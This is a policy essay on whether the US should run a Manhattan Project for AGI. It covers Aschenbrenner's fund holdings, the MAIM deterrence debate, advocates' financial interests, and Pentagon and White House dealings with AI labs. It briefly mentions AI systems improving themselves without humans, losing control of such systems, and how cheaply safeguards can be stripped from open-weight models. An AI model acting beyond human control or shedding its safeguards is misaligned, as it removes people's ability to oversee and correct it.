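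The two largest "top holdings" that HoldingsIntel lists from the fund's March 2026 filing were almost certainly puts, which are bets against chipmakers. They are a fund of chip stocks, at 14.9% of the reported value (about $2 billion), and Nvidia, at 11.5% (about $1.6 billion). Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* calculates that derivatives made up 71.8% of the reported value. Arkolith separates these into $8.5 billion of puts and $1.4 billion of calls, and names the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy as the largest shareholding, at 23% of the shares (about $0.9 billion). If Bloom Energy was the largest shareholding, both of the positions HoldingsIntel lists are too big to be shares, and each is bigger than all the calls together.

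The September filing caused the opposite mistake. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, reported that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had nine positions left. Varun puts the fund's gain before the crash at 439%, so even after losing 65%, it was still up by about 89% for the year. The reported total fell so far largely because the fund had sold its shares to Citadel.

### Which holdings would gain from a state project

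The table sorts the known positions by how they would probably do in three cases. Some were in the fund at different times.

| Position | State project run through contractors | Private building alone | State takes over the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and memory (Bloom Energy, EQT, SanDisk, SK Hynix) | Gain | Gain | Gain if building speeds up |
| Data-centre operators (CoreWeave, Applied Digital, IREN) | Gain if the project rents from them | Gain | Lose if the state builds its own |
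| Anthropic | Gain if it keeps its model | Gain | Probably lose |
| West Coast offices (Kilroy Realty) | Lose if researchers move to a secure site | Gain | Lose if researchers move |
| Puts on chip stocks | Lose if the state buys more chips | Lose if chip stocks rise | Lose if building speeds up |
| Bets against software firms (Adobe, Infosys) | Little direct effect | Gain if AI replaces their products | Little direct effect |

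The fund can profit without a state project, because most of its shares gain from anything that leads to more data centres, and private companies have been building those quickly. Its commercial interest is in public money for chips and power while the companies remain privately owned. That is fairly close to the joint venture in the essay and very different from the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the bomb.

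The puts are harder to explain as self-interest. In the essay, Aschenbrenner expected the project to build "hundreds of millions of GPUs", the chips that Nvidia sells, so an announcement of the project in April 2026 could have cost the fund a lot of money. The puts may have been a hedge against all AI stocks falling together, but even then he wasn't positioned for a sudden government order of chips.

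The fund's investment in Anthropic conflicts most clearly with Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which the government soon absorbs the company into a national project. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment until the company went public. Varun points out that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is also chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to expect the government to confiscate the fund's stake. He may expect the owners to keep most of the value, or he may plan to sell first.

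### Did the essay promote the fund?

The essay can be read as an advertisement for Aschenbrenner's investment firm. He announced the firm alongside the essay and gave the fund the same name, and Fortune calls the essay a "launching pad". He had never managed money professionally, so the essay was probably investors' main reason to trust him. Once the fund was large, the advertising could also have affected share prices. Son reports that Aschenbrenner's online followers searched the fund's quarterly filings for clues about which AI stocks to buy.

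On the other reading, Aschenbrenner believed the argument first and then invested in it. *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes the fund as an essay turned into an investment thesis. Aschenbrenner writes in the essay that he had traded on a forecast before, in early 2020, when he bought masks and bet against the stock market. There is also some evidence that he would give up money on principle. Messinger, who worries that the fund makes an AI race with China more likely, credits him with losing his OpenAI equity because he wouldn't sign a non-disclosure agreement.

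Aschenbrenner probably believed what he wrote, but the essay could still be an effective advertisement for his fund. After the fund opened, he also had a financial reason not to change his mind in public.

In his latest letter, written after his fund lost 65% in a quarter, Aschenbrenner told investors that superintelligence would arrive in 2028, earlier than the 2030 date in his essay. He may sincerely believe this, since AI has advanced quickly, but he may also be trying to keep his existing investors, even if he isn't taking new ones.

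Evidence from before June 2024 would be more useful. Aschenbrenner writes that he had often discussed the project with friends in San Francisco over the previous year. Their dated messages could show whether he held the same views before he planned to invest. It would also help to know what he told the four backers and how much of his own wealth was in the fund.

If Aschenbrenner were investing in a state project, he should have bought when Washington moved towards one and sold when it moved away. HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP* shows that his fund added to its holdings in Applied Digital, CoreWeave and the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms for three quarters in a row, from the end of 2025 to June 2026. In November 2025 alone, the White House ruled out a bailout for AI companies and then launched the Genesis Mission. The steady buying suggests that he was following demand for data centres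 rather than policy. But the fund was growing so fast that it had to buy something, and quarterly filings can't show whether he bought before or after a particular announcement. His lenders caused the one abrupt change, in July 2026.

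## Interested opponents and advocates without a stake

People's positions on a Manhattan Project for AGI do not always match their financial interests. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had a great deal of money in AI when they argued against the project in March 2025. Almost two years earlier, Samuel Hammond, who works at a think tank and was without such a stake, had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

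These exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem. A state takeover could cost the labs' shareholders a lot of money, so an investor who opposes a literal Manhattan Project may be protecting his shares.

### The case against the project in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt and Wang made their case with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) responds directly to the congressional commission's proposal. They imagine the government using emergency powers to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence before any other country does. Many of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because so much of the world's AI talent is Chinese. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and an enemy could attack it.

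China would then have two reasons to stop the project. If the Americans succeeded, they might gain military dominance that China could never reverse. If they lost control of the system, China would be in danger too. The three authors think that supporters of a Manhattan Project wrongly expect rivals to do nothing to prevent either outcome.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting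 nuclear weapons.

The event most likely to provoke an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier labs are planning for this. China would have the same reasons to fear a recursion at OpenAI as at a government laboratory, and a large commercial data centre is about as easy to find as a desert compound. So the argument is against racing to superintelligence, whoever does it, and gives little reason to prefer private labs to a state project that didn't race.

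### Would rivals really attack?

The most damaging reply to MAIM as a deterrent came from the research organisation RAND a week after the paper. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the threat were carried out, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

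Let V be the value to a state of getting superintelligence first, p the chance that a rival successfully sabotages its effort, and L the extra loss from sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily. On average, racing is better than stopping if (1 − p)V is greater than pL. If L is close to zero, as the RAND paper suggests, racing is better at nearly any p below 1. Even if V is 100 and L is 10, stopping is better only if the sabotage would work more than about 91% of the time.

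Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would still suffer heavy losses. It would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and each round of sabotage would signal that something worse might follow. They are arguing that L in the formula is large. They also argue that MAIM could push a state towards less dangerous methods even if it didn't stop the state from racing.

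But RAND's objection does little to support the case for a Manhattan Project. If China's threats didn't deter Washington, China might still carry them out, and taxpayers would have paid for a data centre that no longer worked. Supporters of the project need to argue instead that China wouldn't attack, or couldn't do so in time.

Wildeford comes closer to this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Oscar Delaney. They doubt that governments would have the foresight to act against a rival's AI project before it was too late. They also doubt that either side could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that spying on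 rivals and preparing cyberattacks is already the job of intelligence agencies and military cyber units. But governments prepare many attacks that they never carry out, so this is better evidence that China could sabotage an American project than that it would.

Other critics accept that attacks are likely and think this makes MAIM dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centres became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only credible threat left. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says deterrence would require, among other things, a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Nobody has agreed on such a level yet.

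### Wang, Scale AI and the "AI war"

Wang had publicly urged the government to compete harder only six weeks before the paper came out. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America must win the AI war". In a letter on its website, Scale AI proposed five steps, including cheaper energy and an order for every federal agency to get its data ready for AI by 2027.

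The first step would have helped Wang's company, Scale, most because it sold data. NBC San Diego lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the AI companies Scale supplied. Wang wrote that leading technology companies spend about 60% of their AI investment on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the government spends about 90% on algorithms. That leaves at most 10% for data, so copying the industry would at least triple data's share of the government's AI budget. Wang also wanted that budget to grow until it exceeded China's.

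Scale was also selling to the Pentagon. On 5 March 2025, the day *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, the company announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that it had won a prime contract to bring AI into military planning. The Pentagon gave Scale a $100 million deal that September and raised it to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). By then Wang had left to lead AI development at Meta.

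The letter and the paper are compatible, because Wang never asked the government to build AGI. He wanted it to fight the AI war by buying and using more AI, which doesn't require a Manhattan Project-style compound in the desert.

It is hard to tell whether a state project would have been good for Scale. Any such project would need training data, and Scale already had military customers. But if the leading labs merged, as Aschenbrenner imagined, Scale would have one customer in place of several competing ones, and that customer could largely set the price. Wang's opposition is therefore poor evidence for or against a financial motive.

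### Schmidt's investments and the advice he paid for

Schmidt had advised Congress on AI before, as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission, which published its final report in March 2021, called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion. Schmidt invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, and soon after the final report he took part in Anthropic's first funding round. He also had a large fortune in shares of Google's parent company, and by 2024 he had founded a company that makes military drones.

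Nationalising the labs could have cost Eric Schmidt money at both Google and Anthropic. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, recommends that the United States secure its supply of drones and make more AI chips at home. There are good military reasons for both, but the drone recommendation overlaps most clearly with his business, because a drone manufacturer would gain directly from it. Readers therefore have more reason to check it than the paper's argument about sabotage.

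Two months earlier, an organisation that Schmidt funds had recommended nearly the opposite of what he wrote in March. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president, called for several "Manhattan-like programs" at once. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. The memo also proposed a national infrastructure bank to offer low-interest loans and loan guarantees and to buy shares in AGI infrastructure projects.

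If Schmidt's money determined what people wrote, the memo and the paper should agree more than they do. They do agree on one point, since the memo calls for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States. The memo isn't independent support for the congressional commission, because its request that the government "establish and fund" programmes dedicated to "acquiring" AGI repeats the commission's wording. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the commission's version, was also advising the organisation by August 2025.

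### Hendrycks and non-financial interests

Hendrycks had less to gain financially. He advised Scale AI and xAI, Elon Musk's frontier lab, for a salary of one dollar each, and held no shares in xAI. These roles gave him access to both companies and may have made him somewhat loyal to them, but his pay didn't depend on how well they did.

He did have an interest in his idea succeeding. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, his organisation's lobbying arm, urged policymakers to carry out the strategy. He also edits AI Frontiers, which published his reply to critics with a note disclosing that his centre funds the publication. A researcher whose theory becomes national policy gains standing, and his organisation may find it easier to raise money. That could make him slower to give up the theory, much as Aschenbrenner's fund could make Aschenbrenner slower to give up his forecast.

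### Does the paper protect private companies from the state?

Opposing a Manhattan Project could be a respectable way to keep the state out of private labs, and some of the paper is consistent with that motive. In one table, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer light-touch laws to nationalisation, which suits anyone who owns shares in a lab. Schmidt and Wang also had ties to the industry before the paper.

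But the rest of what Hendrycks and Khoja ask for would be expensive for the labs. They describe a system in which rival states could inspect each other's data centres, and nobody would protect them so heavily that it looked like preparation for a race. The labs would also have to give up, or at least delay, the fully automated research that many of them expect to make them rich. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to publish reasons for China to sabotage the company's data centres.

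People without these investments also reject a race to AGI, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Schmidt's or Wang's word. But some of them aren't fully independent of the paper. Its acknowledgements include thanks to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that institute and led Anthropic's first funding round.

The suspicion is probably right about the preference for light regulation and wrong about the main argument.

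### Supporters with little to gain

Hammond made his proposal in May 2023, 18 months before the commission made its own. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed compelling OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research.

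He sorted AI research into three levels of risk. Companies could keep building products with existing models as they liked. Anyone developing a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would have to accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The largest training runs would be allowed only in secure, government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

Hammond also wanted the government to build models much more powerful than companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see how they fail before anyone sold something similar. He admitted that this might accidentally produce a superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $200 million at most, and thought several billion dollars would let the government study models years before companies could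 build them. Companies now spend far more than that on AI hardware every year, so this part of the plan is out of date.

The labs would lose some of their freedom under this plan, and Hammond hoped the government's own computing would hedge against "runaway corporate power". Safety researchers were the most likely to receive new money, because he suggested that independent groups such as Redwood Research might help run the project. His think tank would gain attention if the idea caught on, and its donors may have interests of their own, but he doesn't seem to have had a personal financial stake.

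His aim was also very different from the commission's. He wanted to prevent an arms race between American companies, and the post never mentions China.

Others wanted a single project for the whole world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one institution to develop advanced AI, with a global ban on anyone else doing so. *Taking control* (2023) gives the same institution closed buildings, security clearances and an isolated network. Aschenbrenner wanted similar security for his project, but MAGIC's purpose would be to learn how to control AI, and a worldwide limit on compute would leave it with nobody to race against. The hardest part would be persuading governments to agree to the ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether this is possible.

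One of the three, Andrea Miotti, worked at Conjecture, a small AI company. Conjecture might have gained from the ban, which would have stopped much larger competitors while letting companies continue with narrow AI, but the ban would also have prevented Conjecture from ever building AGI itself. The other two listed affiliations with Princeton and an international school in Singapore, and neither had an obvious commercial interest.

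*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, discusses a milder version, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It could supply computing to researchers or specialise in safety. The paper argues that an international project would seem more legitimate than a national one, especially if democratically accountable members from every region took part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, on the grounds that a purely national project would concentrate power and frighten other countries. The partnership's security would be somewhat weaker than a national project's but better than a private company's.

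People with little to gain do support centralised AGI projects, but their proposals aim to control the technology or avoid a race. Financial interest probably doesn't explain all support for racing, since several of the commissioners who voted for the race had careers in government and no known ties to AI companies.

People from the industry have also asked for different things. In the Washington Examiner, AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed an Operation Warp Speed for AI and wanted some of the money to go to start-ups. He was certain that, with the right coordination, it would take a year to build an AI that could compress ten years of progress into one. In Portside's *There’s Only One Way To Control AI -- Nationalization*, a writer who had worked in a commercial AI lab wanted the federal government to own AI.

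### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark responded to the commission the day after its report. He argued that any system better than humans at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could quickly improve itself. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, wrote that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, and that countries racing each other would have no time to find out. An American AGI would therefore threaten American security even if China never built one. He wanted the government to support "Tool AI" instead, useful systems for science, medicine or defence that stay under human control.

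Hammond shared much of Tegmark's fear but reached the opposite conclusion, because he thought the best place to study dangerous models was a secure government laboratory. Tegmark's argument is stronger against a race than against a slow state project aimed at safety. Tegmark also overstated his case by accusing the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is controllable. The commission's report contained so little about AGI that neglect is a more plausible charge.

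Tegmark's institute is a non-profit and wouldn't sell anything to either kind of project, but it depends on donations, and frightening predictions can attract money and attention. Musk, who owns xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. A few days before the commission's report, Tegmark told Euronews that Musk's influence over Trump might bring stronger safety standards (Davies, 2024).

But Tegmark had already criticised an AI arms race "driven by corporate profits" in May 2024, in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, so his opposition wasn't a sudden reaction to a project that might exclude a donor's company. He doesn't defend private labs against the state either. In September 2026 his institute called for pressure on AI companies to limit the use of AI for improving itself.

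### An Apollo programme instead

Other critics dislike the Manhattan Project's secrecy more than its size. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published on Lawfare, recommend the Apollo Moon programme as a model. Apollo took about the same share of national output each year as the Manhattan Project, so they weren't proposing to save money.

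They worried that secret military development would turn the public against AI, as they think the association with nuclear weapons turned it against nuclear power. They also thought that a race to build power plants and data centres would suit China's strengths. They expect AGI to have thousands of uses rather than be a single wonder weapon, so they think the country that applies it best will gain more than the country that invents it. Their programme would fund AI education, help for small businesses, alternative research methods, safety work, nuclear energy and a national data infrastructure.

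Matt Chessen was a fellow at RAND and a former diplomat. RAND does a lot of research for the government, so a large public programme might bring it work, but so might a Manhattan Project. Craig Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and by the time of the article he was chief AI officer at Cohesity, which sells software for storing and protecting data. A national data infrastructure could plausibly create business for Cohesity. The article lists both men's jobs at the end but doesn't mention Cohesity's possible interest.

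Martell's job is a reason to look more closely at the data proposal, for example by asking whether AGI needs a new federal data system. The job has little to do with whether secrecy would make people distrust AI.

### Positions and interests compared

| Who | Position | Interest at the time | Does the position serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Against a Manhattan Project | AI shares, a drone company | Partly, since nationalisation could cost him money |
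| Wang | Against | Scale AI's sales to labs and the Pentagon | Unclear |
| Hendrycks | Against | Influence, unpaid or nearly unpaid advisory roles | It raises his standing |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | For several such programmes | Funding from Schmidt, influence | Its funder argued the opposite |
| Laye | For a Warp Speed programme | AI entrepreneur | Yes, if start-ups get money |
| Hammond | For a safety project | His think tank's standing | Only slightly |
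| Hausenloy and colleagues | For one international project | One author's AI company | Mixed |
| Tegmark | Against | Donations and influence | It may help with both |
| Chessen and Martell | For an Apollo-style programme | RAND's research work, Cohesity's sales | Possibly, through the data proposal |

A few cases like these can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that only people who would profit want the state to centralise AGI, but they can't show how much financial interests influence opinion in general. The people in the table are there because they are prominent, and an investor whose views match his investments attracts less notice than one whose views don't. A fairer sample would be all the public comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, with each sender's financial stake classified before anyone reads what they asked for.

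## What the US government has given AI companies since 2024

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs with a stated combined value of up to $800 million, but it committed only about $8 million at the time. Since the congressional commission's report, the labs have gained faster permits, access to secret military networks and considerable influence over their own safety rules. The largest traceable sums have gone to their suppliers, above all Intel.

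Federal contract figures are easy to misread. A contract's ceiling is the most an agency may spend under it. When an agency "obligates" money, it legally commits to pay, and the payment comes later. A White House announcement may involve no money.

### The Pentagon's agreements of 2025

OpenAI got the first agreement, on 16 June 2025. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the agreement was worth $200 million and covered prototypes of frontier AI for combat and office work, which OpenAI was expected to finish in July 2026. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at signing.

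A month later, Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase signed for the same amounts, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) named xAI as the fourth lab, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting arm. The office also described the $200 million as a ceiling. The Pentagon had committed less to all four labs combined than the $9,972,000 the Army obligated for building renovations at a New Jersey base on the day of the July awards.

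There was some reason to expect the rest of the money soon. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's contract was due to finish in one year, whereas many of the Pentagon's other big technology contracts spread their headline value over several years, sometimes a decade. But HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a private tracker's page on the OpenAI agreement, still showed only $2.0 million obligated on 31 March 2026. The Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov also lists a separate October 2025 agreement under which US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training".

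These figures probably understate what the labs earn from defence, because some of their sales go through other companies. Anthropic's models, for example, reached classified users through Palantir, and Anthropic's share of that revenue wouldn't be listed under its own name. Still, the five agreements total $11.5 million, and a programme as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about ten thousand times that every year.

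On the civilian side, the labs at first gave the government a discount. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA (2025)). Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA (2025)). Neither company can have covered its costs at that price. They may have hoped that civil servants would get used to their products and that agencies would pay more later. OpenAI's September 2026 agreement fits that explanation, because GSA describes prices that are still discounted but now depend on how much an agency uses.

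### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, opened its classified networks to more AI companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had already absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The congressional commission wanted to fund roughly the same companies to build AGI, whereas the May agreements cover military use of existing models. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported no contract values. She wrote that the companies will provide resources to get their systems running on the networks, so they may bear some of the early costs.

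Access could be worth a lot even without a payment. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, and a company whose model is already installed has an advantage when an office decides what to buy. The Pentagon is trying to limit that advantage by designing systems that let it switch suppliers. Because the agreements include eight companies, they also protect each one from competition less than a consortium of one or two labs would.

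Two months later, Senator Warren questioned the agreements in a letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). She raised concerns about misuse and asked what Congress and the public would learn about how the military uses the tools.

In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that comes closer to a construction programme. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it orders the building of high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems and tells agencies to bring in the best models from several suppliers. OpenAI had asked for something similar eight months earlier under the name "Classified Stargate". The value to the companies depends on the facilities' budget and who would own them, neither of which the fact sheet specifies.

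The memorandum also directs agencies to help guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Aschenbrenner had argued that startups couldn't protect their model weights without the state. Under this policy, companies receive some state protection while keeping their weights, which is a subsidy in kind. The public also benefits if the weights stay out of Chinese hands.

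### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

Anthropic is missing from the May list because it refused the Pentagon's terms. Until then, it had been one of the military's more useful suppliers. Its models analysed imagery and other intelligence, and on 3 January 2026 the armed forces used them through Palantir in an operation against Venezuela. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, Anthropic executives reportedly expressed concern to Palantir about this use, and Palantir told the government. Anthropic later denied that it had objected to the operation.

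The next week the Pentagon started a programme to test leading models in combat, intelligence and management, and required AI companies to renegotiate their existing contracts. In 1942, government lawyers had similarly rewritten the patent clauses in wartime contracts.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic's technology for "all lawful uses", and said he would cut ties with the company if it didn't agree. On this view, only the law should limit how the military uses a supplier's technology. The June memorandum later turned part of that view into policy by directing agencies to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. The White House also blamed a Biden-era policy for making the military dependent on single suppliers.

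Anthropic wanted to keep safety restrictions on military use, including a safeguard against fully autonomous weapons. Its case is stronger than an ordinary supplier's, because a company that trains a model may know better than the buyer where the model fails. But the Pentagon also had a reasonable concern about dependence, since a commander can't easily plan around software that its maker might withdraw over a policy disagreement.

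The talks collapsed on 27 February 2026. The government apparently cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts, and within hours Sam Altman announced a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Altman told his staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards. OpenAI then argued that its agreement was safer than Anthropic's, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported. OpenAI had commercial reasons to describe its terms favourably, but if its claim is right, Hegseth may have objected less to safeguards than to a supplier writing them into a contract.

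The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" did more damage than the loss of the 2025 contract, under which the Pentagon had committed only $2 million. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the label would stop all military contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Many large American companies do some work for the military, so they might have had to choose between that work and Anthropic.

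Anthropic's advisory council, which Kuiken had joined six months before, didn't prevent any of this. The refusal also fits poorly with a simple theory that the labs want government money above all, because Anthropic gave up money and a rival collected it. But Anthropic did gain support from tech workers, which helps a lab hire.

Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the classified agreements it announced in May over the same restrictions. Relations with the White House have since improved a little. Anthropic attended a meeting there on frontier AI in August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the president's safety accord in September, but neither included a contract. The dispute hasn't ruined the company, whose share-sale prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

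### The Genesis Mission and Stargate

Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission set up a science platform at the Energy Department, but the order can't appropriate money, so the department has to pay for the platform and any awards from what Congress gives it. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, counts 15 federal agencies in the mission but gives no budget.

Within a month, on 18 December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and other officials met representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and AMD, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025). Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site and not the best source for this, published what it called the full list, which also includes the large cloud companies, Palantir, the data-centre operator CoreWeave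 and much smaller firms such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI.

Coinlive also reported that the companies' share prices rose by more than 5% after the announcement. That can't be true of all of them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares at the time. But a listed company's share price can rise when the company is associated with a national project, and its shareholders can sell at the higher price even if no contract follows.

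Private investors financed Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan, though people sometimes mistake it for a government programme because Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI named the first shareholders as SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and itself, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. The president gave the plan publicity and promised to help with electricity.

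### Land, permits and taxes

The government has been more generous with land and permits. On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered faster federal permitting for data centres and told departments to offer suitable federal land. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites that month, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where the government made material for nuclear weapons.

The same order told the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative for large data-centre projects. The support could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had endorsed a very similar list in March. But the order only permitted loans and did not make any, and four months after it was issued, the White House ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies.

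Tax relief has probably been worth more to the largest companies than any contract. The tax law of July 2025 lets a business deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading much of it over several. If all of a hypothetical $50 billion cluster qualified, the deduction would cut its owner's first-year tax bill by up to $10.5 billion at the 21% corporate rate. The owner would pay most of that later, because it would have smaller deductions left for those years. Google and Meta can use the deduction at once because they make large profits, but a loss-making lab can't.

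In return, the US government has asked AI companies to keep new data centres from raising household electricity prices. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to do so in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). If they keep it, they will have to bear grid costs that other customers might have shared.

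### Government stakes in private firms

The federal government has started buying shares in technology companies, and the sums are far larger than the labs' contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a paper for members of Congress from August, lists these investments by the Commerce Department:

| Recipient | Amount | Status |
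|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion | Agreement reached |
| xLight, a chip technology company | $150 million | Final award |
| Nine quantum computing companies | $2 billion | Letters of intent |
| Seven semiconductor companies | $874 million | Letters of intent |

That comes to about $11.9 billion, nearly a quarter of which was covered only by letters of intent when the Commerce Department announced it. The government has also lent money to mining and rare-earth companies such as Lithium Americas and MP Materials. None of these recipients is a frontier lab.

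The labs still benefit if chips become cheaper or more plentiful. In October 2025, Lehane had asked for loans and grants for manufacturers, especially in metals, so policy and OpenAI's wishes overlap here. But officials also wanted American chips and rare earths for missiles, cars and phones, and would have had reason to support these companies even if no lab had asked.

Unlike the loan guarantee that OpenAI's finance chief described, shares give the public part of the gain if the company succeeds. They also make the government less neutral, because a government that owns part of Intel loses money if its policies hurt the company. Officials may therefore give worse advice on chips.

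Trump has also reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI companies, but nobody had published details by July 2026. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, goes much further and would require the companies to transfer a 50% stake to a public fund all at once. The fund would get votes and board seats and pay money out to the public. Companies or shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional, according to the paper.

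The Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often taking some control over their decisions in return. Among Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first. Officials may have chosen well, or private investors may have followed the state because its backing made a company a safer investment. In 2026, Britain started a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

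### Measures against Chinese models

American labs would also gain if customers stopped using Chinese models, and Congress has investigated this issue more than it has legislated on it. The two House committees that reported on 20 November 2026 had spent seven months on the subject and requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as the leading models, so any restriction would raise costs for many American businesses.

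The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress received warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. If lawmakers followed the same course with AI, American model developers could get protection from competitors and public money for the replacements.

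The security evidence comes partly from companies with a commercial stake. The committees consulted frontier developers, and one of their most alarming facts is an American lab's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. The lab judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But the argument doesn't depend on a competitor's word, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sells no models, also judged Zhipu's to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

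The committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of the American open-weight model they want the country to build. That model would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden tampering, but it wouldn't make dangerous abilities harder to get.

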